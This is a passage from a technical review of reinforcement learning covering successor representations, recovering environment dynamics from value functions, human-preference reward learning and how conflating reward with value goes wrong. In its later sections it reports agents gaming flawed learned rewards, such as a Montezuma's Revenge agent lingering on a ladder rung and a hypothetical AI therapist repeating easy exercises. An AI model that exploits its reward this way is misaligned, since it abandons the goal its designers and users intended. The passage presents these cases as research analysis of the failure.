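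*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the *successor representation*, a way to store the two separately. For each starting state, it records how often an agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. An agent that always goes right from A is in A now, in B after one step and in C after two, so its discounted visits are 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

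| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To get the value of a cell, the agent multiplies the visits to each cell in its row by the reward for a step from that cell, then adds the results. The reward is 0 for a step from A or B and 1 for a step from C, so V(A) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

*Reward Bases*, a paper on learning about several kinds of reward, gives the general derivation. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the agent moves from one state to another under its policy, and let r list the average reward for a step from each state. Then

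V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = (I − γP)⁻¹r

The inverted matrix is the table of visits. It contains no rewards, so if the prize at G rises to 2, the agent only has to change one entry in r and multiply again.

The separation is imperfect. On the slippery floor, a step from C earns 0.5 on average, so r includes the chance of slipping. The table of visits also describes one policy, not the whole corridor. It gives 0 visits to A from C, although an agent could walk back there. Inverting the table recovers P, but P covers only the moves that this policy makes. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, describes such methods as storing the answers to certain queries in advance. The agent can then look up those answers with little computation, but it cannot answer other queries accurately.

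### One table, many layouts

An ordinary value function stores only the result of the multiplication. For example, Q\*(B, right) = 0.9 could mean that moving right takes the agent to C and earns nothing, since 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. It could equally mean that the move takes the agent to A and earns 0.171, since 0.171 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.9, or that the agent bumps into a wall, stays in B and earns 0.09.

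The same is true of every entry in the table. An observer can draw any layout of the four cells and set the reward for each move to Q(s,a) minus γ times the value of the next cell. The table fits all of these layouts, so an observer can't tell from the table alone where any move leads.

An observer who knows the reward can do much better. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the Bellman equation to find the value of the next state:

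V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r)/γ

For a right move from B, this gives (0.9 − 0)/0.9 = 1. Only C has a value of 1, so the move leads to C. For a left move from A, it gives 0.81, which is the value of A, so there must be a wall to the left of A. The same calculation shows where the other four moves lead. The six Q-values are therefore enough to reconstruct the whole corridor, but only if the reader already knows the reward and the discount.

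Adamczyk also assumes that moves are deterministic and that no two states have the same value. The closest two values in the corridor are 0.09 apart, so Adamczyk's theorem guarantees the right map even if every estimate is off by up to about 0.02. In a small test problem, the method predicted every next state correctly when the values were precise.

States that share a value cause more trouble. Suppose the corridor had an exit at each end, one next to A and one next to C. Both cells would have a value of 1, and both moves from B would be worth 0.9, so the table would not show which way "left" leads. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that this happens in any maze whose only reward is at a single goal. The value of a cell then depends only on its distance from the goal, and many cells can be equally far away.

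Adamczyk suggests that the observer either rule out next states that are too far away or compare several value functions. If the observer of the corridor also had values for an agent rewarded only at the right-hand exit, C would be worth more than A in that second table, and the ambiguity would disappear.

### Many goals in one environment

An observer can identify a reward by watching an agent pursue it in two different corridors. Letcher and colleagues do the reverse, identifying the environment's dynamics from Q-values for several rewards, each representing a different goal. Agents with such Q-values are increasingly common because researchers often train one agent to pursue many goals.

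If the environment is deterministic, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. Mazes with a single rewarded cell are among the exceptions because they produce ties, but adding a little random noise to the reward breaks them.

Chance makes the problem harder because each action then has several unknown probabilities, while each goal gives the observer only one equation for them. On the slippery floor, Q\*(B, right) is about 0.744, so the average value of the next cell must be 0.744/0.9 = 0.826. Going to C half the time and staying in B the other half gives this average, but so does going to C with probability 0.725 and to A with probability 0.275.

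In general, the observer needs as many goals as there are states, but fewer are enough if each move has only a few possible outcomes. On the slippery floor, where each move has two possible outcomes, one suitable goal is enough if the observer knows which two cells the move can lead to. Otherwise, three are enough.

Letcher and colleagues prove that the dynamics of some environments with as few as four states stay ambiguous even if the observer has the Q-values of every policy at every discount for one reward function. Adamczyk had suggested that values for other policies or discounts might also narrow down the next state, but this result shows that the approach does not work in general.

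*P-learning* is a method for extracting the dynamics from Q-values in practice. While Q-learning adjusts value estimates to fit the environment, P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment to fit them. It starts with a guess about the dynamics, calculates what each Q-value should be if the guess were right, and changes the guess to reduce the difference from the agent's actual Q-value. Where the Q-values fit more than one model, the result depends on the starting guess, so part of the extracted model can come from the person who chose that guess.

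Letcher and colleagues tested the method in FourRooms, a small grid world. One goal was enough for a nearly perfect model when moves were deterministic, four when wind disturbed them, and 20 when the environment sometimes teleported the agent. They also trained an agent to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to four target positions. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012.

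Such a gap is possible because P-learning compares the agent's estimates with one another, not with the true values. If all six Q-values in the corridor were 0.05 too high, an observer who matched each one to the nearest candidate would still find the right next cell every time.

The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies did almost as well as optimal ones at reaching a distant position, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular velocity. None of the original rewards depended on velocity, but the Q-values did, because velocity affects how soon the arm reaches a target. Agents that performed better also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between an agent's return and its model's error.

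In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Letcher and colleagues extracted one model of the dynamics from an agent trained to reach certain positions and another from an agent trained to reach certain velocities. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Most of their errors must therefore come from a common source, perhaps the network design or the extraction procedure, rather than from the agents' different goals.

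These experiments support the containment view, but the Q-values contain the dynamics only in combination with the corresponding rewards and policies. The Reacher agent also could not have used this information to reach a target velocity, because it had no Q-values for such a goal, so someone else had to extract the model and plan with it.

### Reading choices instead of values

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, recover the dynamics from an agent's choices alone. Their agent accepts many goals, including ones with many steps. They assume that the agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and achieves each goal with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

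The method offers the agent two goals that it cannot pursue together and records which one it chooses. On the slippery floor, for example, the agent might have to bet that more than k of its next 20 attempts to move from B to C will succeed, or that at most k will, and then make the attempts. A capable agent switches its bet when k is about 10, which shows that about half of the attempts succeed.

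For a transition with probability p, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of steps in a goal. If p is 0.5, the agent is perfect and n is 51, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.14. An imperfect agent may still know nothing about very rare transitions, because ignoring them hardly affects its success.

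In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about these agents. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. For agents that do well at some goals and fail at others, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives guarantees about particular transitions instead of the whole environment.

If an agent pursues only goals for the next step, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. When such an agent presses "right" in C to reach G, an observer learns that no other button works better, but not whether "right" works every time or one time in a hundred. A short-sighted agent can do well without a model if someone else has already done the planning, for example by designing a perfect potential.

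The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy determines the dynamics. Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough, however its designers built it, so it also gives no reason to credit the knowledge to a reward or a value function.

### Editing what the agent sees

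Neither method is practical when a game has too many states to list and the agent has learned only one reward. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) instead altered one detail of a state at a time and recorded how the agent's value estimate changed. Their agent played Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which players gather materials and make tools. It earned a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, and it gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell.

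Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond, and removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.61% of these states, the agent's value estimate was highest when both were present. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%. Replacing a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, with an unripe one lowered the estimate in 99.31% of states. Visible water usually raised the estimate most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

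The agent has no memory, so its value network seems to use the inventory to judge which achievements are already complete. When the researchers swapped inventories between early and late states, both states got a lower estimate with the late inventory than with the early one in 89.1% of episodes. This makes the diamond result more impressive, because the pickaxe raised the estimate even though extra items usually lower it. It also explains why, although a player needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, the network typically failed by giving a lower value to a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to the same state without the pickaxe.

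The edits show that the estimates depend on the rules of the game in the right way, at least in situations where a rule is about to matter. The edits are weaker evidence that the network represents the rules, because it can pass the diamond test by giving a high estimate when a diamond and an iron pickaxe appear together, without predicting what happens when the agent hits a diamond with the wrong tool.

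### Correcting a value function

Unlike a fixed shaping term, a value function passes the revision test because experience corrects it. The correction can be slow because *temporal-difference learning*, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, in its simplest form updates only the estimate for the state the agent has just left.

Suppose three agents have learned to go right through the corridor. One stores values, one stores visits and rewards separately, and one plans with a full model. Something then changes near the exit. The agents learn about it by starting in B or C, without returning to A.

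| Estimated value of A after the change | Stored values | Stored visits and rewards | Planning with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize at G falls to 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Wall blocks the way from B to C | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

The agent with stored values misses both changes until it walks through the corridor again. The agent with stored visits adapts to the new prize but not to the wall, because its row for A still contains 0.81 visits to C.

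In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues used these differences to study how people make decisions. Participants first learned which of two starting points led to the larger reward. They then started halfway along, where the experimenters had swapped either the rewards at the end or the paths that led to them. Finally, participants chose between the two starting points again. Someone who stores only values would stick to the old preference in both cases, and someone who plans with a full model would adapt equally well to both changes.

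People adapted better to changed rewards than to changed paths, as the successor representation predicts. They still adapted somewhat to changed paths, so they probably combined stored expectations of future state visits with some planning.

Another possible explanation for this result is that people plan with a model but learn about rewards faster than about paths. To test this, the researchers put a new reward in a place that participants had learned to avoid. In the corridor, this would be like adding a reward in A after the agent has learned to go right. The agent has stored 0 visits from C to A, so even a huge reward in A would not change its estimate for C. People also adapted less well to this change than to changes in rewards along their usual paths, which counts against that simpler explanation.

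Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a similar experiment with 520 people, who searched for cash in a virtual apartment or for drinks in a virtual bar. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment adapted well when the rewards changed. But after the paths changed, they switched no more often than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same. Unlike the 2017 participants, they adapted just as well when the new reward was in a place they had learned to avoid.

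Planning with faster learning about rewards could therefore explain the new results. People may instead store the visits they would expect to make if they wandered at random. An agent that wanders from C sometimes reaches A, so a new reward at A would affect its estimate for C. Musial and colleagues consider this second explanation, combined with some use of stored values, more likely, but they say the data are not conclusive. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) write in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that much evidence suggests people and animals use successor representations, but that it is still unknown how they acquire them.

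An agent with a model can also update its values without new experience. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes Dyna, an algorithm that simulates moves with a learned model and updates the values as if the moves had happened. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* tests whether people do something similar by replaying memories.

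Farquhar and colleagues also tried adjusting the model and the values to agree with each other. In small random problems, one version learned values faster than Dyna, but another, which passed information from the values to the model, made the value estimates worse. While an agent is still learning, its values can be a poor source of information about the environment.

### When a forecast becomes a goal

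A value function is a forecast of future reward, so it can be true or false. People often group value functions with rewards because both give higher numbers to better outcomes. If a wall blocks the corridor, the claim that A is worth 0.81 becomes false, but the rule that entering G earns 1 still holds, although a designer may regret choosing it.

The agent in Crafter shows why the difference matters. It ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. By then it often had few rewards left to collect and was about to lose health, which would have lost it points, while dying in lava carried no penalty. Its value estimate was negative in about 72% of the states just before it entered the lava. The agent's forecast was not false, so correcting its beliefs would not have helped. Naderi and colleagues instead changed the reward, and a new agent trained with a penalty of 2 for dying did not walk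 into lava.

A value function acts as an objective when another part of the program is set up to maximise it. Many agents use their value estimates to train the policy. MuZero, a game-playing program, uses them to guide a search through possible moves and then trains its policy on the results. The policy comes to favour states with high estimates, whether or not the estimates are right.

After the corridor's exit moves to the left, an agent that acts on its old values heads for C as if C were its goal, until experience corrects those values. If someone freezes the values, the agent stays in C forever. The same values can therefore function as a belief or as a goal, depending on whether the agent's rewards can still correct them.

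The name "model" can be misleading too. MuZero's designers train its model to predict rewards, values and good moves, but the training does not require the model's internal states to match the real ones. Farquhar and colleagues explain that such a model does not have to capture every detail of the environment, as long as it leads to the right values. In a corridor with an exit at each end, a model that did not distinguish A from C could still lead to the right values. It would then contain only the facts about the corridor that affect the agent's rewards.

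## Human judgments that mix goals with expectations

A frozen value function can act as an agent's goal, as in the corridor whose exit moved. Something similar can happen by accident when a program learns its reward from people. A person comparing two behaviours usually thinks about where each is leading, so her answer depends partly on her forecast. If the program treats her answer as a statement about reward, her forecast becomes part of the agent's goal.

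### Fitting a reward to choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, popularised the usual method. A person watches two short segments of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The *partial return* of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it. If the two segments have partial returns G₁ and G₂, the program assumes that the person picks the first with probability

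P = 1 / (1 + exp(G₂ − G₁))

If two options have equal partial returns, the person is predicted to choose each with a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives the higher option an 88% chance. The program adjusts its rewards until these probabilities fit the person's choices as well as possible, and an agent then trains on the fitted rewards. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 choices take about five hours of human labour.

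Suppose a person compares two steps from B in the four-cell corridor, one to C and one to A. Neither step earns anything, so under the true reward the formula predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either. But someone who wants the agent to reach G will probably choose the step to C, and the program can fit a steady preference for that step only by giving a reward to the step or to C itself. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this happened in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where the learned rewards reflected rewards that people expected later.

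### Judging a delivery van

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested how far people look beyond the segment. They proposed that people judge a segment by its *regret*, the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a) over its steps. This is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. If moves are deterministic and there is no discount, the values in the middle cancel:

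regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the segment ends just before the crash. In another segment, the car avoids crashing but scrapes the wall. Partial return favours the first segment, because nothing bad has happened yet, while regret favours the second.

In the experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. Each step subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, coins added 1, and roadblocks subtracted 1. The workers learned these amounts as sums of money and drove the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers dropped workers who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers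 from 50 people.

They then measured how well each model predicted answers they had held back, using cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual answers. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability.

| Model of the choice | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
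| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, though neither predicted them well. A more direct test held the difference in partial return fixed. The answers still correlated with how much the state's value rose or fell during each segment, with rank correlations of about 0.3, so people were using information that partial return leaves out.

The difference also affected the learned rewards. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but the regret model did so more often with about 90 or fewer. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, the model led to worse driving than random moves.

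The workers had learned the rewards and the rules before judging, so the true V\* was a reasonable approximation of their forecasts. The study therefore shows that people look ahead, but provides little evidence about what happens when their forecasts are wrong.

How much people look ahead also depends on how someone asks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of steering people towards a chosen preference model. They displayed each segment's regret or partial return, trained people to judge by one of these, or changed only the wording of the question. The first two brought answers close to the chosen model. The wording had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. In a follow-up, people were trained in one domain and then judged segments in another. For one of the models, their answers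 in the new domain did not follow the training, perhaps because they were tired. A designer can therefore reduce how much people's forecasts affect the data, but training people in one task may not be enough for the next.

### An advantage under the name of reward

If people judge by regret but the program assumes partial return, it learns advantages and treats them as rewards. It cannot detect the mismatch, because both models add up one number for each step. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, found that this does less harm than one might expect. Shaping with Φ = V\* produces the exact advantages, so using them as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

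Learned advantages are not exact, however, and choices between segments of equal length cannot show whether all the advantages are off by the same amount. Adding 0.2 to all six advantages in the corridor changes none of these predicted choices, but an agent that maximises the total advantage would then shuttle between C and B instead of entering G, as it would with 0.2 added to the task reward. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including segments that continue after the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for every further step. This moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to its correct value of 0.

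The researchers also compared two ways of using the learned numbers in 90 small grid worlds. One agent took the action with the highest number, and the other maximised the sum of the numbers over time. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which agent would do better from whether the numbers around any loop had a positive total and whether the best policy was supposed to end the episode.

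The same paper offers a different reading of how developers trained ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other language models. They fitted a score to people's comparisons of single responses, then trained the model to maximise each response's score without regard to later turns, which amounts to treating the score as a reward and setting the discount to 0. Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained for conversations with many turns. They argue that ignoring later turns makes sense if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already takes them into account.

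A program that only maximises the next number behaves the same whether its designer calls that number a reward or an advantage, because the code and the numbers are identical. This strongly supports the labelling view in this case. The name starts to matter when a developer adds up the scores over a conversation, because a wrong zero point can then favour prolonging the conversation or cutting it short.

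### Three ways to score a segment

Marklund and Van Roy wanted a model that would still work when people hold false beliefs. They compare partial return and *cumulative advantage*, which is regret with the sign reversed, with a third score, the *bootstrapped return*:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

V is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, and it need not be correct.

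In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. Segment A moves one step left, and segment B moves two steps towards the treasure. Some people might think the edges of the grid wrap round, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Suppose the grid is a row of eight cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 8. Each step costs 1, and there is no discount. The table leaves out the prize for the treasure, which would add the same amount to both segments' bootstrapped returns.

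| Score | A, if edges are walls | B, if edges are walls | A, if edges wrap round | B, if edges wrap round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Bootstrapped return | −8 | −6 | −2 | −6 |

Partial return predicts that everyone prefers A. The other two scores predict that a person who expects walls prefers B and a person who expects wrapping prefers A. Both give the same margins, 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

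They differ when the result of the robot's action contradicts the belief. Suppose the edges are really walls, and the robot pushes left from cell 1 and stays there. Someone who believes the edges wrap and judges decisions will think pushing left was the right move. Its advantage is 0, and so is the total for two pushes. Bootstrapped return depends on what actually happened, so one push scores −1 − 1 = −2. Two pushes score −2 − 1 = −3, because the robot has wasted another step and is still in cell 1.

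A program that learns from cumulative advantages therefore rates pushing left in cell 1 as an optimal action. If the program correctly models the edges as walls, it can account for this rating only by assigning a high reward to pushing against the edge. The person's false belief about the grid then becomes part of the robot's goal, and the robot goes to the edge and keeps pushing.

With the bootstrapped return, the program fits two tables, r for rewards and V for the person's estimates. It can separate them because the return includes a reward for every step but V only for the last state. Two segments that end in the same cell have the same V, so a choice between them depends only on rewards. The person prefers one push to two, so the program infers that a push has a negative reward. It then infers from comparisons between segments with different endings that she thinks cell 1 is a good place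 to be. The robot keeps r, discards V and plans with its own, correct map.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the grid's edges wrapped around, and so placed a high value on every corner. The program recovered nearly the same reward from either person's choices, although it saw no pairs of segments that ended in the same cell. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. At the rate Christiano and colleagues estimated, making that many choices would take a person about 15 hours. Larger value estimates slowed the learning, and letting the person compare segments that ended in the same cell sped it up.

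### Two axioms and a theorem

The general result concerns *lotteries*, which here are probability distributions over endless histories. Marklund and Van Roy assume two things about a person:

- Some reward function ranks lotteries as the person does, with a higher total reward ranking higher.
- The person has a picture of how the future unfolds, consisting of a policy and some dynamics. She prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the lottery that continues the first according to this picture to the one that continues the second.

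The picture also requires that the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state not depend on where it starts.

The theorem shows that some pair (r,V) reproduces the person's preferences between segments through the bootstrapped return, and that in any such pair, r ranks lotteries as the person does. The axioms do not require the person's picture of the environment to be accurate, so the reward is correct even if that picture is wrong.

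The proof takes the person's true reward for each step and subtracts the average reward per step that she expects given her beliefs about the environment. V is then the expected sum of these differences from each state onwards. False beliefs can make V badly wrong, but they affect r only through the average. That average is the same for every state and action, so subtracting it does not change the ranking of endless histories.

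The condition on the picture is restrictive because it excludes anyone who believes that some mistakes are permanent. A person might believe, for example, that a wrong turn leads to a poor region from which nobody returns, while the right turn leads to a good one. They would then expect different long-run averages after different segments, so there would be no single constant to subtract.

The bootstrapped model is also fairly robust even when it is the wrong model of how people judge. If they judge by partial return, the program can set V to 0 everywhere and still learn their reward. But if they judge decisions by advantage and hold false beliefs, none of the three models recovers the reward, as with the robot that pushes against the edge.

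It is still unclear which of these cases describes real people. The simulations can't settle this because the simulated people chose according to the same formula that the program assumed. The answers about the delivery van show that the value of the end state matters, but advantage and bootstrapped return both predict that in a deterministic game with well-informed players. The theory also assumes that a person's beliefs stay fixed, but someone who watches a robot bump into the edge may well stop believing that edges wrap round. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to such cases.

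### A small amount of value in the reward

Marklund and colleagues, whose example of the vegetables and the ice cream introduced this problem, later worked out how much damage a mixture of reward and value can do. They say that a learned reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, up to scaling and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV\*

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. V\* is a relative value here: the expected sum of future rewards, after subtracting the best achievable average from each one.

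Their example has three states. An agent in the common state that tries to move on succeeds with probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state, which they call the instrumental goal. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which has a reward of M, and afterwards it returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the common or the intermediate state. With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the numbers are as follows, with V\* set to 0 in the common state:

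| State | True reward | V\* |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 |

A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. A learned reward might be correct except that it gives 1 for the intermediate state. Under that reward, the cycle earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent trained on this reward stays there forever, and its true average is −1 per step, the worst possible.

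According to a condition in the extended version of the paper, any learned reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate state is enough to cause this if the other two rewards are correct. This threshold corresponds to a degree of conflation of about 6%. More generally, Theorem 1 shows that however small the degree of conflation, the agent ends up with the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

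Theorem 2 shows how the usual learning method can produce such a reward. Suppose people judge by bootstrapped return with the correct V\*, but the program assumes they judge by partial return. The people compare pairs of single steps that start in the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others. With unlimited data, the learned reward is V\* plus a constant. The degree of conflation is 100%, even though the people made no mistakes about the environment.

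Theorem 3 shows that, in the three-state example, this learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 for ε = 1/100. Completing the cycle is only worthwhile if M exceeds 1, so the method fails in almost every case where the cycle is worth completing. Longer segments make the learned reward a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, but Theorem 1 shows that a mixture can be just as harmful.

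### Why shaping does not have this effect

The same V\* does no harm when used as a potential. With no discount, the shaping bonus is V\*(s′) − V\*(s), so an agent that stays in the intermediate state gets a bonus of 18.6 − 18.6 = 0 and still loses 1 per step. The bonuses over a full cycle also cancel. Advantages are safe for the same reason. Staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of about −1.19, so an agent that treated advantages as rewards would move on.

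A conflated reward gives the agent the value of a state every time it is there and never subtracts that value later. The 18.6 is a forecast, and nearly all of it comes from the prize of 20 one step ahead. An agent that receives this forecast as a reward no longer needs to collect the prize. It can stay in the intermediate state and keep receiving 18.6, even though the person valued that state because it leads to the goal.

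A conflated reward gives a different result on the relocation test than potential-based shaping did. Wiewiora showed that a designer can move a potential from the reward to the starting estimates without changing the agent's behaviour. If the designer moves V\* out of a conflated reward, however, the agent leaves the intermediate state and completes the cycle. The labelling view correctly explains where the number came from: it was a forecast that the program wrongly treated as a reward. But the agent now pursues the number for its own sake, so its objective has changed as well.

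### From three states to real feedback

The example requires an environment where the agent cannot return to the goal often and can remain in a state with a high value but a low reward. Marklund and colleagues find both conditions in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent for this game on a reward learned from people. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, another agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window. But it sometimes jumped and missed, and Marklund and colleagues think the reward also had the separate fault of crediting near misses.

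Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and then for longer periods. If the learned reward function rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the program gets the most reward by repeating the short exercise.

These cases illustrate the theorem but do not confirm it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a reward learned in a real environment is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V\*, and they have not extended Theorem 1 beyond the three states. A similar error may do little harm where the agent can easily return to the goal or cannot linger on the way to it. For example, an agent that maximises the score of one response at a time cannot accumulate reward by lingering.

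Single responses make it harder to separate goals from beliefs. A person rating a piece of advice may like the answer itself or expect the advice to work, and her rating reflects the sum of the two. The simplest way to make V cancel is to compare two segments that end in the same state, but each response leads to a different conversation, so she never makes that comparison. Marklund and Van Roy note that their method relies on segments that show outcomes as well as actions. If the rater does not know that the advice is bad, a program trained only on her rating will learn to give it.

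Even long segments may not show what a person is rewarding. Van Roy points out that people may keep track of a situation differently from the program, and attach rewards to things that the program's states do not record. The program then has to infer what the person is tracking before it can separate what she wants from what she expects.

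## Progress scores from pretrained models used as rewards

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers now use judgments from language models instead, or from vision-language models, which can also read images. These models have learned from their training data how tasks usually go, for example that washing a cup requires finding one first. When such a model scores an agent's progress and the score enters the reward, one can trace this factual knowledge from the model into the agent's objective, because the model is separate from the agent and existed before it.

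### Comparing unfinished attempts

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pretrained models can judge how much of a task an agent has achieved, without further training. Zhao and colleagues call a pretrained model used this way a "World Potential Model". In the basic version, the model reads a task and the records of two attempts, then picks the attempt that has made more progress. They start with comparisons because a score such as "63% complete" has no clear meaning in many tasks.

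Seven models judged progress in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, and in ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out school science experiments. On average, the models picked the more advanced attempt in 92.52% of pairs, while guessing would achieve 50%. In a harder test, the models received an ordered list of milestones and had to identify which one an attempt had reached. Their average accuracy was 74.71%, while guessing would achieve 20.00% in ALFWorld and 15.27% in ScienceWorld.

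Zhao and colleagues do not call the judge a value function because a value function estimates future reward, while the judge scores what the agent has already achieved, whatever policy it followed. Suppose an agent has carried a dirty cup to the sink when the tap breaks. The value of its situation falls to 0, but the agent has achieved as much as before. The judge is not a world model either, because it does not predict the results of actions. "World" in the name refers to the general knowledge from pretraining.

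Judging progress still depends on facts about the environment, since holding a cup is progress only if the agent can wash a cup it is holding. The ALFWorld test also cannot separate progress from value well, because a planner produced its correct answers by counting the steps remaining. Zhao and colleagues call this count a proxy and found it matched the progress made in all 100 pairs they inspected. ScienceWorld gives points for subgoals already met, so its results are better evidence that the models can detect past achievements.

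### From milestones to rewards

A model first reads the task and one successful expert attempt, then writes a list of milestones, each with a number between 0 and 1. In one example, finding a cup is 0.10, picking it up is 0.25 and carrying it to the sink is 0.40. During training, a frozen judge matches each new situation to a milestone without seeing the expert attempt. The milestone's number is the potential Φ, and the reward for each step is the task reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with γ = 0.99. Carrying the cup to the sink adds 0.99 × 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.146 to the task reward, while a step spent holding the cup without further progress adds −0.0025.

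Zhao and colleagues compared this method with GRPO, a common algorithm that makes several attempts at each task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. GRPO received only the final outcome. These are the success rates of three language models from the Qwen family, averaged over three training runs:

| Agent and environment | Before training | Outcome only | With world potentials |
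|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ALFWorld | 10.93% | 53.90% | 60.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 15.62% | 68.70% | 72.10% |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 22.65% | 48.43% | 53.64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ScienceWorld | 8.59% | 51.56% | 55.39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 13.28% | 66.40% | 74.73% |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 19.53% | 42.96% | 46.09% |

World potentials helped in all six cases, by 5.08 percentage points on average, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the judge's knowledge. Outcome-only training gives every action in an attempt the same credit, while the new method scores each action separately and discounts later rewards. The new method also benefits from the expert attempt through the milestones. Training with meaningless potentials but the same scoring would show how much of the gain comes from the judge.

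### Potentials that do not cancel

If the agent discounted future rewards by the same γ as in the bonus, the intermediate potentials would cancel, as in the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. Zhao and colleagues deliberately prevent this. They multiply the agent's discount by a parameter ρ, which they set to 0.95, so the agent uses a discount of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 while the bonus still uses 0.99. As with an inferred reward that assumes the wrong discount, each arrival in an intermediate situation s′ then leaves an extra reward, here

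γ(1 − ρ)Φ(s′) = 0.0495Φ(s′)

The purpose is to make the agent prefer progress that comes early and lasts. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with three-step attempts and γ = 1. An attempt with potentials of 1, 1 and 1 earns 1 − ρ² more than one with 0, 0 and 1, which is about 0.10 when ρ is 0.95. It earns ρ(1 − ρ), or about 0.05, more than one with 1, 0 and 1, which loses its progress and then regains it. When ρ is 1, all three attempts earn the same.

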